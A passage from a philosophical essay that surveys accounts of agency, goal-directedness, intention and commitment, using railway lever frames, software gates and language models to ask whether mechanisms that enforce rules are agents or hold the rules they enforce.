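The two tests give the most clearly different results for a trained policy. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, so Orseau and colleagues think it strongly invites an agent explanation. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would still play for more, and the goal of winning would no longer predict its moves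 well. The causal test is therefore more useful to someone who has to rely on a system in new conditions.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the causal test gives only a yes-or-no answer and that someone has to label the mechanisms by hand. They propose a graded measure that compares how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal with how well we could predict them by guessing at random.

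In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and the mouse observes where it is. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction based on the goal has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system whose choices cannot affect the goal. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how strongly the behaviour is related to the cheese.

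If we treat "locked" and "free" as the lever frame's options, and its goal as letting trains run whenever this is safe, the frame always takes the right option. It scores 0.69, as high as the best mouse. The measure depends on the system's current rule, whereas the causal test depends on whether that rule would change, so a high score is no evidence that the frame would adapt.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. A score of 1 means that the model performs as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. In a block-stacking task, for instance, a model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measuring ability allows. The score therefore separates effort from skill. The method assumes an agent with a task,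 so it does not help to decide whether something is an agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random movement then looks exactly like perfect pursuit of the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues' rule about goals that a system cannot affect may exclude this case, but Rajcic and Søgaard answer that whether it does depends on how we model the mouse's choices.

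Their more general objection is that the same behaviour can fit a goal described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by putting a different food in the square, just as the imagined change in the inspector's behaviour separated safety from approval. But a researcher has to think of an alternative before testing for it, and there is always a more detailed one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the scores show only how well a formal model fits the system.

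### Agents that sustain themselves

A different tradition, which draws on biology, looks for the boundary and the goals in the system itself. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. It does not have to supply all the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements.
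- **Normativity:** the system regulates its activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

Barandiaran and colleagues show why all three conditions are necessary. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremor, but the tremor follows no norm of theirs. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a norm of the kitten's body, but the cat is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. Its chemistry continually rebuilds both itself and the cell's membrane, this process will stop without food, and the bacterium changes its own movement to reach food.

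The lever frame fails all three. It does not build or repair itself, and the people who use it decide what counts as one frame. The signaller supplies the activity. If a worn tappet lets two trains collide, this is a failure for the railway and its passengers, but the frame can survive unharmed. However, Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, so a railway company might qualify as an agent if it maintains itself and a serious accident would threaten its survival.

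They also say in a footnote that a part that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest of the system, acts as an external constraint because the agent can't influence it. By this reasoning, a fixed gate that enforces a rule is external to the agent even if it sits inside the same machine. A system could then obey a rule perfectly without the rule being one of its own norms.

This view and the causal test can give different answers about AI. A training process adapts its policy to rewards and passes the causal test, but the test does not require it to keep itself going. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They find that a model is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own goals, and only partly meets the condition of asymmetry. They call it an "interlocutor automaton",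 which can carry on a conversation without being an autonomous agent. A model that reads the note about the swapped tools would therefore adapt to achieve a goal that, on their account, is not its own.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that external tests of agency, including Kenton and colleagues', do not explain what starts an act. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own acts. Philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually mean the fourth. The objection is fair to the causal test, which can find the part of a system that adapts but does not explain how it adapts. It is weaker against using the test to rule out the lever frame as an agent, because the frame does not adapt even to pursue a single goal.

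### Does the answer depend on the frame?

If Abel and colleagues are right that agency depends on the chosen frame, then the result of each of these tests also depends on it. They argue this separately for each of their four conditions for agency.

For individuality, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around the whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the best possible policy may change with the boundary.

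Kenton and colleagues show that the source of an action can depend on the choice of causal variables. In one example, a learning system has a "critic" that predicts rewards and an "actor" that acts on those predictions. Their method finds two agents with different goals when the model includes all the variables but only one when it includes fewer, and they regard both descriptions as accurate. The same applies to an electorate. If the model contains only the result of each referendum, the result may well respond to what the measure would achieve, and so look like an agent's decision. If the model also contains each person's vote, it is the voters who adapt, and a fixed counting rule determines the result.

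Behaviour alone never determines a system's goals, so identifying them requires a further principle. Any behaviour is consistent with valuing every outcome equally, for example. Researchers exclude such explanations by preferring simple or useful ones, but that preference is part of the frame, and it can change the result. In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The analysis favoured the agent explanation by a wide margin if agents could switch goals, but favoured the device explanation if each agent had to keep one goal throughout.

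Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The thermostat that checks itself each evening adapts if its policy is only the current switching rule, but not if its policy also includes the evening check, because that policy never changes. The dispute over whether a note in a prompt changes a model's policy also depends on what counts as the policy.

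A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed measured in one frame into the speed in another, so observers need not disagree. Abel and colleagues have no such conversion for agency yet. But some facts are the same in every frame. For example, after the bridge opens, the notches keep their shape unless somebody recuts them. Two people who draw the boundary differently, one around the whole signal box and the other around the metal, may disagree about the word "agent", but they will predict the same thing about the levers.

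So frame-dependence undermines the question of whether the signal box is an agent in itself, but we can still ask which part would change its rule, in response to what, and how soon. The choice of frame also seems more constrained than Abel and colleagues suggest when they call it arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues require that experimenters can measure and change every variable in the model, which excludes many frames, and the purpose of the inquiry excludes more. For example, a railway that opens a new crossing tomorrow morning needs to know what will adapt before the first train arrives, and nothing will if the engineers have not heard about the crossing.

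## Acting for reasons: intentional accounts of agency

If we ask engineers why they removed a lock from a lever frame after a new bridge opened, they might answer that the two routes no longer cross and that the lock was delaying trains. The causal test of agency detects only that the locking changed along with the track. Many philosophers think the engineers are agents because they changed the locking for a reason.

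### One event, several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The answer has to give a reason for acting, such as "to let the express through". The question does not apply if the person was unaware of doing the thing or moved involuntarily. A signaller who sneezes and knocks a lever can tell us what caused the movement but had no reason for it.

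People are often aware of what they are doing under one description but not another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar without knowing it. Anscombe and Donald Davidson treat this as one event with two descriptions. If we describe it as switching on a light, it is intentional, but if we describe it as warning a burglar, it is not. Davidson's "Agency" (1971) gives a general test, on which an event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the burglar is also something you did.

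Suppose a signaller pulls lever 2 to clear a signal, and the same pull slides the blade that locks lever 1. By Davidson's test, the signaller, not the frame, locked lever 1.

Similarly, if a programmer writes a rule in March and the software gate blocks a deletion in June, we can describe writing the rule as blocking that deletion. Davidson borrows Joel Feinberg's name for this, the "accordion effect", because we can stretch the description of an action to include more of its effects. When the baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues tested blocked changes it should have allowed, its programmers blocked them unintentionally, much as you alerted the burglar.

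This gives the critic who thinks that all control is some agent's control a principled way to identify the agent. But that agent may no longer control anything, like the designers who died while their railway frames were still in use.

### Reasons as causes, and the climber

A signaller may have two reasons for holding a train. Another train is approaching, and the signaller would be glad to annoy a driver who was rude that morning. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argues that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought nothing else could explain how we can have many reasons for an action and act on only one of them.

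On this view, a reason consists of a desire and a belief, such as the desire to avoid a collision and the belief that holding the train will prevent one. This suggests the simple theory that a movement is an intentional action if a desire and a belief both make sense of it and cause it.

Davidson himself published a counterexample in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief make sense of letting go, and they caused it, but he did not let go intentionally, and his letting go was not an action at all.

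Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur outside the body. In a case from Roderick Chisholm, a man sets off to murder his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew acted when he drove the car, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

The theory must therefore require attitudes to cause a movement in the right way, and it can't define "the right way" as the way agents control their movements, because that control is what the theory was meant to explain. Davidson doubted that anyone could meet both requirements. A natural suggestion is that the intention must keep guiding the movement. If the climber had decided to let the rope out slowly, he would have let it out slowly, but when the rope slips because his hands are trembling, no intention controls its speed.

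Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* describes a case that challenges this suggestion. A man tries to raise his arm, and a neuroscientist intervenes between the attempt and the movement. The arm's rising depends on the attempt, but if anyone raised it, the neuroscientist did. If the neuroscientist copied every attempt exactly, the movement would even follow the man's intention closely. Hornsby answers that the connection is of the right kind when the man exercises his capacity to raise his arm. She accepts that this analysis is circular and thinks we should stop looking for a non-circular one.

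*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) proposes giving up causal theories and starting from the intuition that control identifies agency, with Frankfurt's notion of guidance as the model. The climber fails to act because he lacks control over his hands, so action seems to require control. But the case gives no reason to think that control is enough for action. A thermostat switches reliably in response to the temperature, without anything like the climber's slip, but it has no wish that the switching could carry out.

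On Davidson's theory, an enforcement mechanism would act only if its own desire and belief favoured the block and caused it in the right way. The notches in a lever frame are neither desires nor beliefs. A gate's list of rules is slightly more like a belief, because it can misrepresent what a policy permits. But Davidson argued in 1982 that only creatures with language have beliefs, which would exclude dogs and babies as well as gates. Many of his successors set a lower standard for animals but still require internal states that represent the world.

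### Doing something by staying still

The frame and the gate work by keeping things from happening. That alone doesn't show that they don't act, because people also act by doing nothing. In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) gives the example of someone who decides not to take a chocolate and leaves her arm where it is. She refrains intentionally, but her refraining is not a bodily movement or any other event. A theory on which every action is a movement caused by a desire and a belief leaves out such cases.

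Hornsby adds that we explain intentional omissions in the same way as actions. If a woman spoils a show to take revenge on its producer, the explanation is the same whether she drugged the star or just failed to turn up. Randolph Clarke has defended the causal theory by arguing that people who intentionally omit to do something usually have an intention not to do it, and that this intention plays a causal role.

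A signaller might leave lever 1 alone because a train is on the other route, or the frame might lock lever 1 in place. The lever stays put in both cases, but we explain the first by what the signaller wanted and believed, and the second by the shape of a notch in the locking mechanism. So exercising a veto can be an action, depending on what explains it.

### Velleman's missing agent

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), David Velleman complains that the standard story leaves out the person. In that story, desires and beliefs cause a movement, and the person seems to be only the place where this happens. An addict may inject heroin because of a desire and a belief while knowing that it would be better to resist. In another case, someone meets a friend to settle a small disagreement, but they get into a shouting match and the friendship ends. He later realises that old grievances had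 already led him to resolve to end it. He might well feel that his resentment was speaking, rather than he himself.

Velleman looks for a mental state, rather than a soul or some special kind of cause, that does the agent's job of comparing motives and adding its force to one of them. As Speaks (2004) explains in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, this state cannot be a motive that the person might step back from and review, because the agent is always the one doing the reviewing. Velleman chooses the desire to act in accordance with reasons, that is, to do what makes sense to oneself. Anyone who suppressed that desire would no longer be able to act as an agent.

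This comes close to looking for sovereignty within a mind, since Velleman wants a part that no other part can review. But being beyond review is not enough, because nothing else in the signal box overrules the locking either, and the locking does not compare the reasons for one route with those for another. To satisfy Velleman, an enforcement mechanism would need a motive to do what the reasons support, and that motive would have to help cause the block.

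Alfred Mele replies that a desire cannot be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He thinks the addict does take part in the action, but defectively. Speaks finds an ambiguity in the proposal. A desire to act for *some* reason may be impossible to lose, but it can't determine which of two motives prevails when both supply reasons. A desire to act for the *best* reason could, but people can lose it and still be agents.

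Hornsby argues that it is a mistake to look for an agent among a person's parts, because agents are human beings. Someone who learned everything about the nerve impulses that lift an arm, from an account that never mentioned the person, would understand how the arm rises but not what it is to raise it. If she is right, it is also a mistake to look for an agent among the parts of a signal box.

### Korsgaard and the whole agent

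Christine Korsgaard agrees that an action must belong to the whole agent but looks for what unites the agent's parts. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, Garnett explains that this requires both efficacy and autonomy. You are efficacious when you take suitable means to the end, and autonomous when your behaviour results from your own activity and not from a force at work inside you.

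Garnett illustrates the second with a political comparison. A Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only as a private person, but when Canada's foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada is making it, because of how Canada is constituted. For Korsgaard, people have something like a constitution too. When two of my desires conflict, I can choose between them on a principle I regard as my own, but if the stronger desire simply wins, I am a spectator. On this view, being an agent therefore partly consists in having a kind of authority.

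Korsgaard holds that animals can act, as well as human beings. Kohler (2021) explains that on her view plants, artefacts and animals all have some organisation towards ends, but only animals move intentionally, because a representation of the world guides them. Human beings can also weigh reasons and choose between them. Like other artefacts, the lever frame is organised towards an end, but no representation of the trains guides it.

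A block would count as a human-style action only if the whole mechanism produced it on its own principle. *The Activity of Reason* (Korsgaard, 2009) distinguishes conforming to a requirement from following it, which means taking it as an instruction. A locked lever conforms perfectly, but it does not take the requirement as an instruction.

Garnett doubts that action needs a general principle. He uses Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot bring herself to sign the papers. She sides with her desire to keep the child without adopting any rule for similar cases. The decision seems deeply her own, and it is hard to see why we should deny that she acted.

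Another problem is that if following rational principles is what makes something an action, irrational actions seem impossible. Korsgaard answers that an action can be defective and still be an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. Garnett points out that Korsgaard's argument contrasts acting on principle with being a "mere heap" of impulses, which leaves no obvious room for degrees. Korsgaard introduces degrees by saying that some principles unify a person better than others, but Garnett thinks she only hints at why agency should require that kind of unity.

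### Dennett and the thermostat

Daniel Dennett's account requires much less. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume that the thing will work as its makers intended. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as having the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and expect it to act rationally on them. Dennett holds that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour from the intentional stance, the system really has beliefs and desires.

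Critics object that this account also applies to thermostats. We can predict a thermostat very well by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes it is 18, and so will turn on the heating. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett accepts that a thermostat differs from us only in degree but argues that the degree matters. The states of a simple thermostat are hardly about temperature, because the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank. If we gave it more ways to find out about the room and act on it, such as eyes to see whether the occupants are shivering and the means to order fuel, its internal states would fit fewer other surroundings. Eventually it would be natural to say that it represents the room, although there is no exact moment when this begins.

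Dennett also requires that the intentional stance let us predict things we could not easily predict without it. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is fails this requirement, because we already knew it would not move.

The lever frame and a gate with a short list of rules both do badly by this standard, because engineers can already predict everything they do from their designs.

Everyday language uses the word "agent" even more broadly. *Agents and Their Actions*, an article on agency without intention, notes that we speak of cleaning agents and analgesic agents, and that many philosophers don't consider these to be real agents.

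### Simple organisms and a robotic vacuum cleaner

Tyler Burge thinks that agency began long before minds. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) counts a paramecium's swimming as primitive agency. This single-celled organism swims by beating its many tiny hairs in coordination, and it has no beliefs or, on his view, even perceptions. The whole organism swims, whereas digestion goes on inside an animal without being something the animal does. Swimming can also succeed or fail in serving the organism's needs.

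By this standard, the gate is more like a heart valve than a swimming cell, because it does a job for the computer but has no needs of its own. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe the common view that living things are agents because their organisation gives them causal power over *themselves*.

The philosopher Fulda places bacteria between machines and thinkers because they adapt too well to be mere automata but cannot respond to rational norms in the open-ended way that thinking agents can. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), James DiFrisco objects that agency is a psychological concept and that extending it to all life risks implying hidden self-awareness. One way to ease this conflict is to treat Davidson's theory as an account of intentional agency only, which leaves room for simpler kinds.

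Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, do without a single threshold. They describe each system by how far it has seven capacities:

1. **Representation:** detecting and representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. **Goal-directedness:** having goals or values and using its resources to pursue them.
3. **Expectation:** assigning expected values to possible behaviours.
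4. **Decision-making:** selecting and starting a behaviour by expected value or some other criterion.
5. **Planning and self-monitoring:** working out and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. **Learning:** noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
7. **Autonomy:** exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

For Chai and Railton, the most minimal form of agency is starting one of a fixed set of responses, as a motion-sensitive light switch does. A sponge larva has more agency than the switch. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. A robotic vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering about, checks the dust from time to time and turns itself on or off. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva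 and the vacuum cleaner are agents of a limited sort. Both use information to get something done, unlike a speck of dust that a draught might carry along the same path.

The gate has a little of the first and fourth capacities, since it registers a command and selects "pass" or "block" by a criterion. The frame has less, because nothing in it moves until someone pulls a lever. Neither can be overruled in normal use, but this hardly raises their scores, because autonomy in this list means using the other six capacities independently, and they have almost none of those.

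### Comparing the three cases

| Account | What makes something an agent | Lever frame | Software gate | Signaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | It does things for which "Why?" has an answer that gives its reason | No | No | Yes |
| Davidson | Its beliefs and desires cause what it does, in the right way | No, but the signaller locks the lever | No, but the programmer blocks the command | Yes |
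| Velleman | A desire to act in accordance with reasons plays its part | No | No | Yes, but not fully when acting from compulsion |
| Korsgaard | The whole system is the author of the movement | No | No | Yes, to the extent that the signaller is unified |
| Dennett | Beliefs and desires help us predict it | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Burge | It is a whole organism whose behaviour serves its needs | No | No | Yes |
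| Chai and Railton | It has some of the seven capacities | Almost none | Very few | All seven |

On each of these accounts, the signaller is an agent and the other two have at most a trace of agency. It is therefore easy to find systems that can veto an action without being agents. The accounts differ more over systems with two-sided control, such as the thermostat.

On the accounts of Anscombe, Davidson, Velleman and Korsgaard, control without agency is common. Thermostats, engine governors and the part of the brainstem that regulates breathing all have it. But these accounts can also exclude too much. Davidson's language requirement excludes a cat that opens a door to get out, and tired or resentful people often fall short of Velleman's standard for full agency.

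On Dennett's account, few systems control action without being agents. If a system can both bring about and prevent an outcome, and corrects its errors, we can usually predict its behavior by attributing a goal to it. But then knowing that something is an agent does little to help us predict how it will behave when conditions change. A thermostat counts as an agent on this account, for example, but it won't look for another way to warm the room when the boiler fails.

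On Burge's account, control without agency is common among machines and bodily organs but rare among whole organisms. A robot that did everything the sponge larva does is a problem for this account, because its lack of biological needs would apparently be the only reason it was not an agent. Chai and Railton avoid this problem by counting the vacuum cleaner as an agent. Their profile does not specify how much of each capacity something needs before we should hold it responsible, though they think companies have enough for the law to do so.

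### Do language models act for reasons?

If a customer asks a language model why it cancelled a booking, it may reply that the fare rules allowed a refund. Anscombe's question "Why?" then seems to apply, but Davidson would ask whether that reason caused the cancellation or whether the model composed a plausible answer afterwards.

People, too, can be wrong about why they acted. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been the real ones. They did not conclude that people never act for the reasons they give, and a model's mistaken explanations would not show that models never do. If a model cites the fare rules as its reason for cancelling a booking, an experimenter could change the rules and see whether it still cancels. If it doesn't, the rules made a difference, but this doesn't show that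 the model wanted anything.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, look for a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They define agents as systems that things can be *up to*. An electric door interacts with its surroundings, but how it does so is not up to the door. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, how it can interact with them, and what it has learned and done as an individual.

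They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. As a way forward, they suggested combining an existing architecture for simulated characters, which store their experiences and use them to plan, with Coscientist, a system that designs and runs chemistry experiments.

Developers have since moved in that direction. Chai and Railton report that most modern AI agents already have components for planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation, so a system's own history can influence what it does next. This weakens the 2024 conclusion, at least for systems that keep a record of their history. But people still set most of the goals. The passenger of a driverless taxi chooses the destination, but the vehicle works out how to get there, so the route may be up to the vehicle.

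Going where the passenger asks does not by itself disqualify the taxi from being an agent, because a human driver does the same. But a human driver can also refuse the fare or give up driving, and can do either for a reason.

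## Being held to a rule and holding a rule

Suppose two signallers work the same levers on alternate shifts, and a mechanical lock prevents either from clearing two conflicting signals. One night a fitter removes the lock without telling anyone. The first signaller still keeps the routes apart because trains might collide, but the second, in a hurry, pulls both levers. Their records were identical until that night because the lock held both of them to the rule, but only the first signaller also held the rule. That signaller had a commitment, an attitude that keeps someone to a course or rule and shapes their further reasoning.

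### Intentions that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of commitment in a 1987 book on intention and planning. Davidson had explained intentional action as action caused by a desire and a belief. Bratman argues that an intention for the future is a state of mind distinct from both, which we can define by its role in a person's planning.

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) describes a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and so must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. The traveller also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine before the traveller weighs its merits. The traveller then compares only the speed and cost of the remaining options, a taxi or a bus after the meeting. The intention to fly home poses a problem, and the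 plan to meet the friend limits the solutions the traveller considers. Bratman calls this second role of intentions a "filter of admissibility".

Intentions also resist reconsideration. Suppose you decide to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and then find that the tickets cost more than you expected. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which gives you no general reason to go on if the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that reopening a decision takes time and can upset other plans that depend on it. It can therefore be reasonable to go to the theatre even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the concert, as long as the gain would be too small to justify that time and disruption. People rarely calculate this and instead rely on habits about when to think again, which Bratman judges by their long-term results. But someone who comes to believe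 that the theatre has burned down has to reconsider.

The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned this idea into logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. An agent x has a "persistent goal" that φ if three things hold. The agent has chosen that φ will come true later, believes that φ is not true now, and will not give up the choice before believing either that φ has come true or that it never will. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the definition in full logical notation. In shorter symbols, it is:

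Pₓφ ≡ CₓLφ ∧ Bₓ¬φ ∧ [(Bₓφ ∨ Bₓ□¬φ) precedes ¬CₓLφ]

Pₓ stands for x's persistent goal, Cₓ for what x has chosen and Bₓ for what x believes. Lφ means φ is false now but will come true later, and □¬φ means φ is false from now on. A signaller with a persistent goal of getting the express through will try a second route if the first is blocked, and will stop trying only once they believe the train has passed or never can. A 1994 survey page titled *Cohen and Levesque* lists the properties of intention that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman. One is that agents need not intend every side effect they expect, so a signaller who holds a goods train need not intend to annoy its driver.

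In 1992, Munindar Singh pointed out some odd consequences of the original logic. A persistent goal could come true without the agent doing anything about it, and nobody could intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal has to be for something not yet done. Creel and colleagues deal with the first problem by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever, and with the second by tying each action to its own outcome, so that a lumberjack intends a deeper cut with every stroke.

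Standing rules still fit the definition badly. "Never clear both signals" does not describe something that is false now and will come true later. Restating it as the goal of finishing a shift without a conflict does not solve the problem, because after one slip the signaller would know that this goal was out of reach, could drop it, and would then have no reason to avoid a second slip. Someone who accepts the rule treats the slip as a fault and keeps applying the rule.

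### Obliged, but with no obligation

People who take Hart's internal point of view towards a rule use the rule to guide their conduct and to criticise departures from it, including their own.

In Hart's example of a gunman's victim, we would say that the victim was obliged to hand over the money, but not that the victim had an obligation to do so. If the gunman drops his weapon and the victim runs off with the money, the victim has done nothing wrong and has no reason for self-reproach. Hart also imagines an observer who watches a traffic light and notes only that cars will probably stop when it turns red. The observer can predict the traffic but misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

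The gunman's victim can refuse and face terrible consequences, but a signaller cannot move a locked lever at all. Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* discusses an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit that includes both situations. Machine gunners under attack are tempted to run. An army can chain them to their guns, threaten to punish deserters, or rely on a norm that the gunners accept. The chain works whatever the gunners think, but the threat works only if they fear the punishment, and the norm only if they hold it.

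### Ulysses and the mast

People sometimes constrain themselves. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The economist Schelling (1980) opens *The intimate contest for self-command* with this passage, and the philosopher Jon Elster made it the standard example of precommitment. As Verbeek (2007) explains, Elster holds that people commit themselves when they act now to reduce the options they will have later.

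This is a different sense of "commitment" from Bratman's. Once Ulysses hears the song, he wants to go to the Sirens and struggles against the rope. He no longer has any attitude in its favour, but it still holds him, as it would hold a prisoner. Another captain might instead resolve not to steer for the Sirens. He could still turn towards them and relies on himself not to, which is a commitment in Bratman's sense.

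Elster thinks that Ulysses needs the rope because his resolve would fail. Verbeek traces this to Elster's definition of preference, on which a person prefers one thing to another if and only if they choose it when offered both. If the song makes the captain prefer the Sirens, then by definition he will steer for them. This definition settles the question too quickly, because it implies that nobody who resists a temptation ever preferred to give in. Bratman's account allows for a captain who badly wants to turn but does not reopen the question. Whether a real captain could do this is an empirical matter, and in Homer many sailors failed and died on the Sirens' beach.

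*Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978) gives more ordinary examples. Some people have had their jaws wired shut to lose weight, and some smokers carry no cigarettes, so they have to beg for each one. The wire removes an option, while having to beg only makes smoking harder. Schelling describes such people as behaving like two people competing for control.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who orders them to tie him up or the one who later begs them to let him go. However strong the rope is, the crew could untie it, so his precommitment depends on their own commitment to his first order. A chain with no key would hold him without their loyalty, but it would also keep him at the mast after the danger had passed.

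### Rules that nobody can break

Computer scientists face the same choice when they write rules for multi-agent systems, in which many programs or people interact. In 1993, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed that law and computer systems are both, at the right level of abstraction, "normative systems". The paper *Normative Systems* adopts this position. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits Jones and Sergot with the distinction between regimentation and regulation. Regimentation prevents participants from breaking a rule, while regulation leaves them able to break it but is meant to ensure that they choose not to.

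A bank can regiment its own records so that no account is ever overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. A ticket barrier also regiments, by keeping people without tickets off the platform, while an inspector fines those who travel without one. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the choice between preventing violations and responding to them as part of the designer's task. They call the second method "enforcement", but regimentation is the strictest form of enforcement if the word is used more widely to mean stopping violations or making them impossible.

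Under regulation, participants need some representation of the rule to take it into account. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a driverless taxi that exceeds a 50 km/h limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. To break the limit for that reason, the taxi needs information about the limit and a way to weigh it against the emergency. If its makers had fitted a device that capped its speed at 50 km/h, the taxi would have stayed within the limit without representing it.

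### Why enforcement does not need commitment

These cases support a short argument:

1. A mechanism enforces a constraint when the forbidden actions cannot occur, whatever the system tends to do.
2. A mechanism can achieve this without the system having any attitude towards the rule.
3. A commitment to a rule is an attitude of the system towards that rule.

Enforcing a rule on a system therefore does not require the system to be committed to it. Ulysses at the mast is an extreme case, since his attitude at the time is the opposite of what the rule requires. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises.

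The first premise may require more than a mechanism can do, because a mechanism such as the software gate covers only the actions its makers described. King (2016) notes in *Governing Governance* that regimentation assumes designers can build hard constraints at all. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a complete set of constraints is possible only in small, controlled environments. Even a complete description does not help if the mechanism cannot stop the event, as with the train that overruns its signal.

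A defender can answer that the gate fully enforces the rule "run no command on this list", although its makers wanted something broader. The levers at the small junction that Calvert describes have only 32 combinations, so the makers could check each one, and the rule they built could match the rule they meant. One such case is enough to show that enforcement can exist without commitment. On a computer where people keep installing new programs, however, the argument covers only the list, and somebody who cares about the purpose of the rule has to keep the list up to date.

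A critic of the second premise can say that many rules need interpretation. Suppose a social media platform bans explicit images, and an automated moderator receives a video that teaches women to examine their breasts for cancer. Whether the ban applies depends on its purpose. A mechanism that can work this out has to understand the rule, and understanding a rule might already seem to be an attitude.

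But someone can understand a rule without accepting it. In an example from Joseph Raz, a person who eats meat warns a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The speaker applies the rule correctly without being committed to it. A moderator could interpret the ban in the same way. Perhaps, as the critic might insist, only an interpreter who cares about the rule will handle doubtful cases well. The commitment would then belong to the interpreter, and the people who post the videos would not need it. If we count the interpreter as part of the system, then part of the system does hold the rule. Even then, the objection applies only to rules that need interpreting, and the rule about two levers does not. Whether the commitment behind the levers belongs to their designers is a separate question.

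The remaining objection is that a regimented rule may not be a rule. Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint nobody could violate would look more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm. We do not say that a falling stone obeys a rule. The third premise treats commitment as an attitude towards the same rule that the mechanism enforces. If regimentation turns the rule into something else, enforcement and commitment never concern the same thing, and comparing them is pointless.

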